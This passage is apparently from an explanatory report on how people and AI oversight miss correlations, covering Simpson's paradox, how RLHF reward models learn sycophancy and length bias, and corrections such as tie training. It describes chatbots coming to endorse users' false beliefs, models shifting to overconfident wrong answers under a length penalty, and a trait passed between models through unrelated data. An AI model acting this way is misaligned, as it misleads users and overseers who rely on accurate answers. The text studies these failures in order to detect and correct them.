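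Jennings, Amabile and Ross (1982), in *Informal covariation assessment*, compared judgments based on data with judgments based on theory. For the data-based judgments, participants saw material they could have no theory about, such as ten pairs of numbers. They judged whether the relationship was positive or negative and then how strong it was. The true correlations ranged from 0 to 1, and people reliably noticed only those above roughly 0.6 or 0.7. Even then, they tended to underestimate the strength. When people judged relationships they had theories about, without seeing any data, they tended to overestimate the strength.

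A correlation of 0.6 is strong. In the earlier example, where users liked 85% of flattering answers and 60% of plain ones, phi was only 0.28. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first comes from pairs of numbers and the second from yes-or-no features, but they suggest that someone who wasn't looking for a gap of 25 percentage points could easily miss it.

Results from newer experiments are mixed. Ambuehl and colleagues cite one with yes-or-no variables in which many participants saw effects only a quarter as large as those in the data. In another, with continuous variables, participants' estimates of how much one variable changed with the other were about right on average but varied a lot between individuals. Jennings and colleagues used pairs of numbers, which are also continuous, so the type of variable can't fully explain why they found people so insensitive.

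### When a prior belief should count

Lauren Alloy and Naomi Tabachnik (1984) argued in *Assessment of covariation by humans and animals* that people and animals combine what they expect with what they observe. They mostly follow the data when the data are clear and the expectation is weak, and mostly follow the expectation when it is strong and the data are unclear. When both are strong and disagree, they often follow the expectation. Alloy and Tabachnik did not regard this as a defect in itself, because a single set of observations is usually small and noisy, and a belief may summarise many earlier ones.

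A prior belief can legitimately change an overseer's estimate a great deal when she has seen only a few answers. Suppose that earlier audits of similar chatbots found that flattery raises the share of good ratings by 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 5. An overseer then reads 30 answers, half of them flattering, and finds that flattery lowers the share by 5 points. With about 75% good ratings, the standard error of her result is about 16 points. The usual method of combining the two estimates, which weights each by one over the square of its standard error, gives a rise of about 9 points, so she is right to keep believing that flattery raises ratings. If she had found the same fall in 1,000 answers, the standard error would be under 3 points and the combined estimate would be a fall of about 1.5 points, so she should give up the belief.

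This argument justifies using a prior belief only if the belief rests on good evidence, and the clinicians' beliefs did not. It also doesn't apply when the task is to describe a fixed set of cases, as it was for the Chapmans' students. If an overseer's report on a set of transcripts includes her expectations, a reader with the same expectations may mistake the report for independent confirmation and count the same belief twice.

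People can also keep a belief by assuming a third variable that reconciles it with the data. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a medical task by Ng and colleagues in which patients recovered equally often with and without a medicine. Participants spontaneously assumed that the untreated patients had stronger immune systems or milder illness, which would explain why an effective medicine showed no benefit. The reasoning is sound, since such a difference can hide an effect, but nothing in the data suggested that the groups differed in this way.

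### How a third variable reverses a comparison

The participants in that task had imagined a confound, but a real one can do more than hide a relationship. Suppose an auditor checks a model's answers to 100 requests from each of two groups of users. The model makes 25 errors for group A and 16 for group B, so it appears to serve group A worse. The auditor then sorts the requests by difficulty.

| Requests | Errors for group A | Errors for group B | ΔP (A minus B) |
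|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | −0.05 |
| Hard | 24 of 80 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | −0.10 |
| All | 25 of 100 (25%) | 16 of 100 (16%) | +0.09 |

Group A has the lower error rate on easy requests and on hard ones, yet the higher rate overall. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It happens because each overall rate is an average of the easy and hard rates, weighted by how many requests of each kind the group sent:

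Group A: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% = 25%

Group B: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%

Most of group A's requests were hard and most of group B's were easy, so each group's overall rate is close to its rate for that kind of request. If group B had sent group A's mix of requests, its overall rate would have been 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34%. The difference in mix therefore adds 18 points to the gap between the groups, and the model's better performance for group A subtracts 9, leaving the 9-point gap the auditor first saw. If both groups had sent the same mix, no reversal would have been possible.

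The counts are too small to support any conclusions about a real model. One more error on group A's easy requests would have made the two groups' rates on easy requests equal, and none of the three gaps in the table is large enough to rule out chance.

Reversals also occur in real data. *Estimating causal strength* (Waldmann and Hagmayer, 2001) cites a study of 1,314 women in the north of England in which smokers appeared to live longer than non-smokers over the following 20 years. The younger women were more likely to smoke and generally had longer left to live. The paper also cites graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which seemed to discriminate against women until researchers compared admissions within each department. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

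An auditor should not always split the cases, because almost any relationship can appear if the data are divided in enough ways. Splitting the Berkeley applicants by how well they roller-skated, for example, would not have helped show whether there was discrimination. Waldmann and Hagmayer take a rule from the philosophy of causation, which is to hold constant the other things that affect the outcome, but not anything that the suspected cause brings about. In the example, difficulty could be either kind of variable. If group A happens to ask about harder subjects, the auditor should compare requests of similar difficulty. But if the requests count as hard because the model handles group A's dialect poorly, difficulty is part of how the model fails this group, and sorting by it would hide the problem.

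Sample size is also a practical limit, because six yes-or-no factors would divide an audit of 200 transcripts into 64 subgroups, with an average of about three transcripts in each.

### Whether people control for a third variable

Waldmann and Hagmayer gave 36 students a two-page list of 80 samples of tropical fruit, showing whether each had been irradiated and whether its quality was good. Overall, 40% of the irradiated samples were good, compared with 20% of the others. On each page taken separately, however, irradiated fruit did worse: 44% against 75% on one page, and 0% against 14% on the other. (Half the students saw a mirror image of this pattern, and the researchers reversed their ratings to match.)

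All the students rated the effect of irradiation from −10 to 10, and the groups differed only in what they knew about the pages. Students who learned that the pages covered two types of fruit, which irradiation was expected to affect differently, gave an average rating of −4.33. Those who learned that the pages belonged to two investigators who had received the samples at random gave 5.17, and those told nothing about the pages gave 4.75. So students could control for a third variable when they had a reason to, and they sensibly ignored one that didn't matter, but without a prompt they looked only at the totals.

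In a second, harder experiment, forty students went through 80 index cards, one patient per card, and rated a medicine's effect from 0 (none) to 10. They could not take notes or reorder the cards. Overall, 65% of treated patients and 35% of untreated patients lost their symptom, but the medicine made no difference within either sex, since 80% of men and 20% of women lost the symptom whether or not they were treated. Half the students read a one-sentence hint that the medicine might affect men and women differently. The cards were in random order for half the students and sorted by sex for the rest.

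| | With hint | Without hint |
|---|---|---|
| Cards sorted by sex | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Cards in random order | 4.5 | 3.6 |

Only the students who had both the hint and the sorted cards gave a clearly lower rating. Each card stated the patient's sex, so the students had all the information they needed, but the hint did not help when the cards were in random order.

In a third experiment, 96 students with no training in statistics studied a list of 100 cases in mixed order and could take notes. The relationship between the two main events disappeared when the third was held constant. Students gave lower ratings when the instructions described the third event as another possible cause of the outcome than when they described it as a result of either main event or as an earlier step leading to the suspected cause. Their ratings roughly followed the rule about when to control, which they had worked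 out from a short description and a diagram.

People have also failed to account for a third variable when comparing groups of people. Schaller and O'Brien (1992), in *'Intuitive Analysis of Covariance' and Group Stereotype Formation*, showed participants how well two groups had solved anagrams. One group solved fewer overall, but it had mostly attempted longer ones, and it did better once length was taken into account. This is almost the same problem as the one with easy and hard requests. Participants often ignored the difference in difficulty and formed the wrong impression of the groups. They did better when they had more time or when the experimenters drew their attention to the difference.

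Fiedler, Walther and colleagues (2003), in *Inductive Reasoning and Judgment Interference*, had participants judge women's and men's success at two universities. Women did worse than men overall but better at each university. In five experiments, even highly motivated participants inferred from the overall result that women did worse at each university too. Participants judged correctly in three further experiments, which made the university more noticeable and gender less so, and added timing cues that clarified the university's causal role.

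The most favourable evidence that people can control for another cause comes from *Acting as Intuitive Scientists* (Spellman, 1996). Participants saw a series of plants that had received one, both or neither of two coloured liquids, and rated how well each liquid worked. In one experiment, the overall ΔP for the blue liquid was always zero, but its ΔP with the other liquid held constant was 0.33, 0 or −0.33. Ratings of the blue liquid fell as this second ΔP fell. The plants appeared one at a time, so seeing cases in sequence does not always prevent people from controlling for another cause.

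Spellman's participants knew from the start that both liquids might matter. A later version of the plant task replaced one liquid with a star on the flowerpot and varied how much participants were told about the star. Overall, plants given the liquid flowered 20 percentage points more often than plants not given it. But among pots with stars, plants given the liquid flowered 13 points less often, and the same was true among pots without stars. People who learned that the star marked a device for feeding the plant rated the liquid at −12.5 on a scale from −100 to 100. Those who were told only that some pots had stars rated it at 8.7, and those who were told nothing about the stars rated it at 22.4. In this last group, 12 of 20 people said afterwards that they had noticed a connection between stars and flowering, and these 12 rated the liquid lower than the other eight did.

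It isn't clear why people managed this with plants shown in random order when the students with the index cards did not. One possible reason is that the people who knew about the device had to rate the star as well as the liquid, while nobody asked the students to judge the effect of sex on recovery. Having to judge the second cause may lead people to keep track of it.

### Predictions for overseers

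None of these experiments used AI outputs or people who oversee AI, so their implications for oversight are predictions that need direct tests.

The first prediction is that overseers will report biases they expect even when the outputs don't contain them. To test this, a researcher could give one group of auditors transcripts in which flattery and ratings are unrelated, and give another group transcripts with the same counts for a feature nobody expects to affect ratings, such as semicolons. If expectations influence auditors as they did the Chapmans' students, more auditors should report a relationship for flattery than for semicolons.

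Overseers are also likely to miss real relationships that they have no reason to expect, particularly moderate ones. The Rorschach study suggests a more specific, testable prediction that an unexpected relationship will be harder to find when the same transcripts also contain one that seems likely but isn't real, because people can report that one instead.

The third prediction is about overseers who compare a model's error rates for two groups of users when one group's requests are harder. They should tend to blame the model for a gap that comes from the difficulty of the requests, or to miss unfair treatment of a group because its requests were easier. Telling them that difficulty matters should help most when the cases are already sorted by difficulty.

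Professional auditors may do better than these predictions suggest. They can spend days on a set of transcripts, sort it in a spreadsheet and calculate the rates for each subgroup, whereas the students could not reorder their index cards. But auditors can sort by difficulty only if someone has thought to record it.

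## How correlations in human feedback pass into a model unseen

A reward model learns whatever features are more common in the responses labellers prefer, so choices that are each sensible can together teach a chatbot something that nearly every labeller would reject.

### A thousand sensible choices

Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer agrees with a belief the user has stated and the other contradicts it. The user is right in 800 cases and wrong in 200, and the raters pick the accurate answer 90% of the time in each group.

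| | Comparisons | Agreeing answer wins | Correcting answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| User is right | 800 | 720 | 80 |
| User is wrong | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| All | 1,000 | 740 | 260 |

These raters don't favor flattery, since they reject nine out of ten answers that agree with a mistaken user. The answer that agrees with the user still wins 74% of all comparisons because most users are right, so accuracy confounds the correlation between agreement and the raters' preference.

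Reward models usually learn from such choices through the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards, or scores, of the two answers. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

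Now take a reward model whose only input is whether an answer agrees with the user. It has one score for agreeing and one for correcting, and the best-fitting gap between them is the one that reproduces the overall win rate:

r_agree − r_correct = ln(740 / 260) ≈ 1.05

Developers then train the chatbot's policy, which is its way of choosing answers, to earn high rewards without moving too far from where it started. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the optimization strength, and then rescales the probabilities so that they total 1. For a policy that starts out agreeing half the time, a strength of 1 multiplies the odds of agreeing by 2.85, which raises agreement to 74%. A strength of 2 multiplies the odds by 8.1 and raises agreement to 89%.

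The chatbot now agrees at these rates with everyone, including users who are wrong. Its overall accuracy has still risen, from 50% to 64% and then 73%, because four in five users are right. A developer who tracked only average accuracy would see steady improvement while the share of users' false beliefs that the chatbot endorsed rose from 50% to 89%.

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't remove the reward gap, but only measures it more precisely. Chance leaves the gap uncertain by about 0.14 in either direction with 1,000 comparisons, and by about 0.014 with 100,000. Adding raters doesn't help either if they share a tendency. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that if stress during labelling shifts many raters' judgments in the same direction, averaging won't remove the shift, and it will enter the reward model. They offer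 this as a hypothesis, without data showing that stress has this effect, but the arithmetic applies to any shared tendency. Raters are also unlikely to notice the pattern, because each one handles too few cases.

### When the reward model can partly tell who is right

The example is a limiting case, because real reward models process the full text of the prompt and the answer and learn at least something about accuracy. Suppose the reward model also has an internal check on whether the user is right, and the check is correct some fixed share of the time. With the same 1,000 comparisons and an optimization strength of 1, the policy that began at 50% ends up as follows.

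| Accuracy of the check | Agreement with users who are right | Agreement with users who are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74% | 74% |
| 70% | 76% | 67% |
| 90% | 83% | 40% |
| 100% | 90% | 10% |

A check that is right 70% of the time hardly helps. It flags 380 users as wrong, but 240 of them are right, so the agreeing answer still wins most comparisons for flagged users and gets the higher reward. With a perfect check, agreement itself adds nothing to the reward. Agreement has weight because it stands in for accuracy, so that weight shrinks as accuracy becomes easier for the model to detect.

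Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured how much five public reward models' agreement with a user depends on whether the user is right. They kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest without a user's opinion in the prompt, then added a user's suggestion. An older model scored the user's answer highest 63% of the time when the suggestion was wrong and 60% when it was right, so its agreement had almost nothing to do with accuracy. The four newer models did better. The one that agreed with the fewest wrong suggestions agreed with 24% of them and 96% of the right ones. Another agreed with 58% of the wrong suggestions and over 99% of the right ones.

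### The covariance theorem

The step from reward to behaviour follows a general rule, which Shapira and colleagues prove for any behaviour and any fixed reward:

average of g after training − average of g before = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / E(e^(βr))

Here g is a score for the behaviour, such as 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The covariance and the average on the right-hand side are taken over the chatbot's answers to a prompt before this training. Training therefore makes a behaviour more common exactly when, among those answers, the behaviour is positively correlated with e^(βr), a weight that grows exponentially with reward.

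In the worked example, at strength 1, agreeing answers have a weight of 2.85 and correcting ones have a weight of 1. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.85 = 0.46, and the average weight is 1.92. Dividing the covariance by the average weight gives 0.24, which is the rise from 50% to 74%.

When the optimization strength is small, the rule simplifies to

change in g ≈ β × Cov(g, r)

For a behaviour that an answer either has or lacks, this covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward between answers with and without it, where p is the share of answers that have it at the start. In the example, the estimated change in agreement is about 0.26β. This estimate is accurate at β = 0.1, where agreement rises by 2.6 percentage points, but useless at β = 2, where it would put agreement above 100%.

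Because of the factor p(1 − p), a chatbot that almost always or almost never agrees with mistaken users changes little. If it initially agreed with only 2% of them, the same reward gap at strength 1 would raise that to about 5.5%. Under strong optimization, however, a few answers with very high rewards can matter more than the averages. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and 10% have a reward of 3, while every correcting answer has a reward of 0.5. Correcting answers have the higher average, so at a strength of 0.1 agreement falls slightly, from 50% to 49.6%. At a strength of 1 it rises to 64%, which a check on average rewards would have missed.

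The theorem takes the reward as given. To explain why a reward model might favour sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues assume an ideal one that can match the raters' choices on every prompt. Such a model would favour agreement with a mistaken user only if the raters tended to favour it too. The researchers suggest this could happen when people rate answers to their own questions, since a rater who holds the mistaken belief may prefer to have it confirmed, but they haven't tested this.

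The 1,000 comparisons show that an imperfect reward model can give weight to an irrelevant feature even when raters are unbiased. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. Preferred answers may have more of the feature on average, or the feature may be correlated with real quality, in which case the model gives it some of the weight that belongs to quality.

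Shapira and colleagues also tested actual reward models. They took factual questions and added a user's mistake, either as a tentative suggestion or as a challenge to the chatbot's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to endorse the mistake and 64 with instructions to correct it. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake got a higher average reward.

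They then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on prompts where the reward was higher for agreement, and less common on the others. They had measured which prompts these were using answers from a different model, so the result isn't circular. Optimization favoured correction on most prompts, yet the chatbot was more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning than before it. This is consistent with the theorem, because a minority of prompts can outweigh the rest if their reward gaps are larger or the chatbot's behaviour on them was less consistent.

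### Whether raters like flattery

A common explanation of sycophancy is that raters enjoy seeing a model agree with users. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested this on three public collections of preference data. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers; in Chatbot Arena, members of the public voted between two chatbots; and in Community Alignment, annotators from five countries chose among four answers. A language model rated each answer on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly validating it, and judged whether the claim was valid.

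The first four rows of the table give the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last row gives the same difference for answers that the grader flagged as agreeing inappropriately. All figures are in percentage points.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
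| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Inappropriate agreement | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |

Much of the raters' overall preference for agreeable answers is a preference for answers that were right to agree. If raters simply liked flattery, they should favour agreeable answers at least as much when the user is wrong. In two of the three datasets, they favoured them more for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones, and in Community Alignment the preference reversed. Chatbot Arena is the exception, since its voters favoured agreeable answers most on invalid moral claims. Even there, voters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer (by 3.5 points) when the user had made an invalid claim but seemed open to disagreement.

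When exactly one of two answers agreed inappropriately, raters chose it about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment, compared with 10% for the imaginary raters in the worked example. Real raters don't seem to look for unwarranted agreement, but they don't reliably reject it either. Measurement error may explain part of their apparent failure to reject it, since mistakes in flagging inappropriate agreement pull all three figures towards 50%.

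The grader matched human judgments on about 92% of nearly 400 test items. But when Bhattacharjee and colleagues had two other language models repeat the grading on two of the datasets, any two of the three graders agreed only 54 to 61% of the time on which answer was more agreeable, or that neither was. The overall gaps stayed positive under all three graders. The gaps for particular kinds of claim are less certain, because some may rest on little more than 100 comparisons. If half of those were ties, chance could move a gap by about 13 points either way. With that margin, the gap for invalid moral claims would still be above zero in Chatbot Arena but indistinguishable from zero in Community Alignment.

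Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on any of the three datasets, so they can't say how much sycophancy each would produce. They warn that data full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward, as happens in the worked example.

Replacing the raters with an AI judge can introduce the same association. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model write grading instructions for each. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. When they trained a small model on instructions emphasising these values, it agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared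 with 36.9% when the instructions emphasised the opposite of each value. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values, whereas its direction varied among 20 values picked at random.

### Length bias and its corrections

Developers have worked on length bias for longer than on most other biases of this kind. Reward models trained on human choices tended to score long answers highly, and chatbots trained with these models became wordy. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on school mathematics problems. They compared wrong answers of about 180 words with correct answers of about 170 words, and with correct answers padded to about 480. An older reward model did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually picked the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for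 length, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

To reduce a reward model's preference for long answers, Fein and colleagues found the direction in its internal activations that separates padded answers from concise ones, and removed that component before the model computed its score. In the older model, the correlation between reward and length on a general benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The method failed for sycophancy because it couldn't reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other losses.

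Another approach is to subtract a penalty from the reward. Shapira and colleagues mathematically derived the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy, but they have not tried it in training. In the worked example it would be 1.05, the same as the gap the reward model had learned. The penalty has to apply only when the user is wrong, so applying it requires a reliable detector of agreement and a way to know which beliefs are false.

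### When correcting one bias feeds another

Penalizing one feature does not reduce the reward a chatbot can earn by exploiting others. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call the result "reward bias substitution" in their paper of the same name. A correction reduces reliance on the feature it targets, but training shifts the chatbot toward another feature that also earns reward without improving the answer.

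They showed this with length. They trained a small language model against a public reward model, subtracting a penalty from the reward for every token (a word or piece of a word). They repeated the training four times at each of three penalty levels. These are the averages with no penalty and with the highest penalty.

| | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length of answers (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
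| Confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | unchanged | unchanged |

The penalty worked as intended, and anyone who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called it a success. But the model also became more confident and less accurate on questions where it had to produce the answer itself. Reinforcement learning without the penalty didn't change confidence or accuracy on these questions, so the penalty caused the change.

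A length penalty discourages expressions of doubt because they take up space, and reward models already tend to score them low. All five models that Fein and colleagues tested scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure". Sycophancy showed no significant change under the penalty in these runs, so the penalty doesn't affect every known bias equally, and an overseer can't assume in advance which ones it will affect.

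Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed this way can show whether the correction removed a bias, moved it, or went too far and made answers worse. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every test answer. Their proof constructs cases with the same reward model, correction and test data, but different starting chatbots. The test scores are identical, but the trained chatbots end up with different faults or none, because the outcome depends on answers that the chatbot later produces, which are not in the test set.

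A published length correction shows how such a test can mislead. Lamparth and colleagues applied the correction to five reward models and found that, across all prompts together, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five models now scored longer answers lower, and in three of those the relationship was stronger than before the correction. As in Simpson's paradox, the pooled correlation hid the pattern within prompts. Selecting a chatbot's answer depends on the within-prompt comparison, because the candidates all respond to the same request.

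None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with the evidence needed to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted to another feature. In five, the quality of answers fell in at least one setting. Twelve others improved the trained model's answers but didn't report what happened to a stated set of other features, and the remaining 13 didn't measure the quality of the trained model's answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing against the corrected reward with at least two different starting models, then reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. This catches a shift only to the features on the list, which is one reason it would be useful to have tools that describe preference data automatically or show raters what a model has inferred from their choices.

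### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't require a list. They add ties to the training data, meaning pairs of equally good answers that differ in features that shouldn't matter, and randomly label one answer in each pair as the winner. For flattery, a tie could be the same answer with and without a compliment to the user.

Random labels still affect what a model learns. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the training penalty for one comparison is ln(1 + e^−m), where m is the winner's lead in reward. If a model gives the flattering version a lead of 1, the penalty is 0.31 when that version is labelled the winner and 1.31 when the other is, an average of 0.81. With no lead, the penalty is 0.69 whichever version is labelled the winner. Training therefore shrinks the lead towards zero. Accuracy keeps its weight because the two answers are equally accurate.

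Moya and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimization, which uses the same formula to train a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. They trained a small language model to choose the better of two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which was better, but in the training data, irrelevant details such as the age of the building and the size of the lobby were almost perfectly correlated with quality. The tests kept, removed or reversed this correlation.

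| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ strongly in them | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The two sets of ties were the same size, so extra data can't explain why one helped more when the correlation was reversed. The team's post, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, reports a further check with a simple neural network. When the correlation was reversed, the network's accuracy after ordinary training stayed at about 25% as the number of comparisons rose from 2,000 to 128,000. With ties as a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70% once the training set had grown to 32,000.

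Some ties are more useful for training than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on ordinary comparisons, then picked the ties where its rewards for the two equally good answers differed most. In a similar hotel task with the correlation reversed, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. In a task where the number of emojis in an answer had been correlated with its safety, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. A large difference in reward between two equally good answers is also direct evidence of a shortcut, much like the change in diagnosis when Adebayo and colleagues pasted a hospital tag onto an X-ray.

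Ties can reduce a model's reliance on features that nobody has named, if the two answers happen to differ in them. But in the experiments, the researchers had planted the irrelevant features and knew how to build the ties. Neither paper tested the method on unaltered human preference data or checked for substitution the way Lamparth and colleagues recommend.

A rater also has to recognise when two answers are equally good, and one who is impressed by confident wording may call a confident wrong answer and a hesitant right one a tie. A reader raised this problem in the discussion below the team's post, imagining quick judgments that correlate at 0.8 with true quality and careful ones that correlate at 0.95, with both going wrong in much the same cases. The team agreed that ties based on the careful judgments could teach a model not to rely on whatever misleads only the quick ones, but could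 not correct an error that the careful judges also make.

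## Whether people notice bias in training data

A labeller who rewards flattery sees only a few of the comparisons that make up the pattern. Someone inspecting a set of training photographs has a better chance of noticing bias, because the whole pattern can fit on one screen. In the facial-expression experiments of *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar tested whether members of the public notice such bias, and most participants reported no bias.

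### Photographs sorted by race

The researchers built 12 versions of their prototype. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports that in the first experiment, most of the happy faces in the training pictures were white and most of the sad faces were Black. The second experiment left out a race, for example by showing only white people in both categories. The third used these sets, their opposites, and a set with no link between race and emotion. For this experiment, the researchers recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants.

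The table shows what the five sets in the third experiment would look like with 100 photographs each, if race and emotion matched completely wherever they were linked. ΔP is the share of white faces that are happy minus the share of Black faces that are happy.

| Training set | Happy white | Sad white | Happy Black | Sad Black | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White happy, Black sad | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 |
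| Black happy, white sad | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | −1 |
| All white | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| All Black | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | undefined |
| No confound | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

In the first two sets, race and emotion are perfectly correlated. The all-white and all-Black sets can't show such a correlation because each contains only one race. Instead, they leave out some of the people the model will be used on, and to notice this a person has to think of faces that aren't there.

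The researchers asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally. In all three experiments, most participants noticed no bias in the training pictures. They began to see bias when the system itself performed worse for one group, for instance by misreading Black faces but not white ones. In the third experiment, Black participants were more likely than white participants to report bias, often only when the unhappy faces were Black.

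### What the answers can show

Sundar told Penn State that people failed to recognise the link between race and emotion "even when it was staring them in the face". That may be right, but answers to the question can't establish it. To answer that the system is unfair, a participant has to notice that the sad faces are Black, expect a model to learn race from them, and regard the result as unequal treatment. A participant who doesn't do all three will report no bias.

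People did call the system biased once they saw it fail on Black faces, so they weren't simply unwilling to accuse a computer of racism. They may still have had a narrower idea of unequal treatment than the researchers did, one that included misreading a person's face but not an unbalanced set of photographs that hadn't yet harmed anyone.

It is harder to tell what participants expected the model to learn, because smiles and skin colour predict the label equally well when they are fully confounded in the training data. A participant could notice the racial pattern, assume that the software looks at mouths, and honestly answer that it treats everyone equally. That participant would misunderstand machine learning, and getting better at noticing covariation wouldn't correct the mistake. Sundar's other remark, that people often "trust AI to be neutral, even when it isn't", fits this explanation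 at least as well as it fits a failure to see the pattern.

Black participants' answers don't follow the strength of the correlation either. The first two sets in the table have equally strong correlations, so someone who judged by correlation alone should object to both. Black participants objected mainly to the one that showed their own group as unhappy. They may have noticed only that pattern, or they may have noticed both and thought only one was harmful.

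To separate these possibilities, a researcher could follow the question about equal treatment by asking how the system would classify a smiling Black person and then, with the pictures out of sight, how many of the sad faces had been Black. People who couldn't answer the last question probably hadn't noticed the pattern. Those who answered it correctly but expected the system to recognise the smile would have seen the pattern without expecting the model to learn it. The order matters because asking about race first would tell people what to look for.

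If most participants did miss the pattern, the result would fit the earlier evidence on relationships that nobody expects. These participants came to look at a tool for reading emotions, whereas people in the classic studies of illusory correlation knew they were learning about two groups.

### Showing people what the data contain

People can find faults in training pictures when a single picture is enough to reveal them. In an earlier experiment with a similar prototype, Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, showed 430 people a sample of labelled faces. Either every label was right, or half the happy faces were labelled "sad" and half the sad ones "happy". Participants rated label accuracy at 6.10 out of 7 in the first case and 1.77 in the second. The comparison with the race experiments isn't exact, because participants were asked about the fault by name here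 but not there. But the ratings show that people look at such pictures closely enough to check them one by one.

Some participants then saw the system classify two Black and two white faces. When it got both white faces right and both Black faces wrong, they rated its racial bias at 4.07 out of 7, compared with 1.70 when it got all four right. Chen and Sundar point out that people form a strong opinion from very few examples. But the rating is close to the middle of the scale, and some doubt was reasonable, because two random mistakes among four such faces would both fall on the Black faces one time in six.

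Accurate labels also made people trust the system more, which is a problem if the data have a fault that the labels don't show. Before seeing the system perform, people who found the training data credible rated the system's competence at about 5.6 out of 7, and those who didn't rated it at about 3.4. After seeing biased performance, both groups rated it at about 3.6, but those who found the data credible were still more willing to take its advice. A sample of correctly labelled but confounded faces could therefore wrongly reassure people about the training data.

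Showing users the racial make-up of the data may be a better remedy. Chen and Sundar cite a 2021 study by Ariful Islam Anik and Andrea Bunt, in which information about the demographics of training data helped users identify biases. They also cite their own 2021 study, in which users looking at labelled data couldn't tell a racially imbalanced set from a balanced one. A summary may therefore help users notice bias that they miss when looking at the photographs.

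However, the summary has to count race within each emotion. In the set with happy white faces and sad Black faces, half the people are white and half are Black, and half the faces are happy and half are sad. The set with no confound has the same totals, so a display of racial diversity would make the two sets look identical.

*Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), an experiment with 597 participants, found that people expected a system to be fairer and trusted it more if they saw signs of racial diversity in its training data. Signs of diversity among the labellers had the same effect, although data can be badly confounded even when a diverse group has labelled it correctly. According to Elon University's *Chris Chen explores how racial diversity cues and user feedback shape trust*, inviting participants in the same experiment to give feedback did not significantly change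 their willingness to use a biased system, but made them less willing to use an unbiased one, particularly if they were white.

All of these experiments tested lay users. A data scientist with the same photographs could tabulate race against emotion in a few minutes, if the records included race and she thought to use it. She might also know not to assume that a model will rely on the smile rather than on race. These experiments can't show how much a data scientist's training helps when nobody has mentioned race.

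### A preference hidden in numbers

A person can find the bias in the face data by counting, but other training data can change a model in ways that nobody could work out by reading the examples, however carefully. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the clearest case, subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait.

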